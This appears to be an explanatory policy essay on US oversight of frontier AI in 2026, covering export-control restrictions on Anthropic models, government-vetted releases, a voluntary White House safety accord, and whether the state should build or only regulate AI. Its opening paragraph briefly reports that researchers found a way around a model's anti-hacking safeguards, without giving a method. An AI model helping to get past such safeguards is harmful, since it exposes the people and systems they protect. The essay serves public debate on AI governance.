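Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department imposed the restrictions in an unpublished letter, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to cut off every foreign national. Anthropic could not check users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

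On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the norm. The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, similarly called it "a licensing system in disguise" and complained that the government had produced no expert evaluation to justify the order against Anthropic.

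A nuclear licence has published criteria, and the operator can appeal. The federal framework covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the definition changes whenever a company releases a more capable model. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models that includes. De Mooy accepts that officials must keep some tests secret but argues that they could still publish the thresholds and deadlines, as export rules for encryption have done for decades. A secret process may stop a dangerous release but gives developers little guidance on how to become safer.

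In September the administration turned to self-regulation, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The one-page document commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

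The accord is legally weak, with commitments that are only "morally binding," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline and show it very little. Amodei has asked Congress for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, covering internal use as well as public release, with power to block training or use if a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards can handle. No regulator is currently required to hear from auditors. Representative Lori Trahan's plan would change that by letting the government accredit private bodies that work inside the developers and call in regulators when a company falls short, according to thezvi in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

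### Whether the state should do the work

The strongest practical argument for government involvement is security. A company cannot give its staff security clearances, intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or threaten a hostile government. The strongest attackers RAND describes have all the resources of a major state, and few private businesses have had to resist such an opponent alone.

Some people conclude that the state should run frontier development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about the company's security, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that no startup could handle superintelligence, and expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A state project would not have to please investors, and the US Navy's record with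 nuclear reactors shows that a government organisation can run a dangerous technology well for decades.

Other government organisations have done badly at this kind of security. The National Security Agency lost control of some of its hacking tools, which an anonymous group published in 2017. Within weeks North Korean hackers had used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where guards had grown used to false alarms, and reached the building that held much of the country's bomb-grade uranium.

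States can also hide accidents and other dangerous incidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat until 1992. In 1949 the US government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its Hanford plant in Washington State to test ways of detecting Soviet reactors, and people who lived downwind did not find out until 1986. A state that builds AI would be investigating itself and could classify the evidence, whereas a company would have to answer to a regulator.

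A government that built powerful AI would also have to regulate it. Congress faced a milder form of this conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry. Congress split the agency because the two jobs conflicted, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975. A government AI project would likewise need a separate regulator, with enough clearance to inspect all of the project's work and enough independence to stop it even if the president strongly supported it.

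The hardest objection to government control of AI is that it concentrates power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block releases could demand changes to what models may say. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes this worry less theoretical. After Anthropic refused to let the military use its model without restrictions, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. If the government owned the leading model, it wouldn't need a company's consent to use it without restrictions.

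AI developers could get much of the security benefit of state ownership while remaining private. Private companies run American nuclear plants, while the government defines the attackers they must withstand, tests their guards and shares intelligence about threats. For AI, agencies could vet staff, warn developers of attacks and test their security by trying to steal the weights. A separate regulator, with published rules and a right of appeal, could decide whether a developer had passed. Developers would still face commercial pressures, and SL5 might still require the government to do more than advise. But if officials abused their power over a licence, a company could challenge them in court, which nobody inside a secret state project could easily do.
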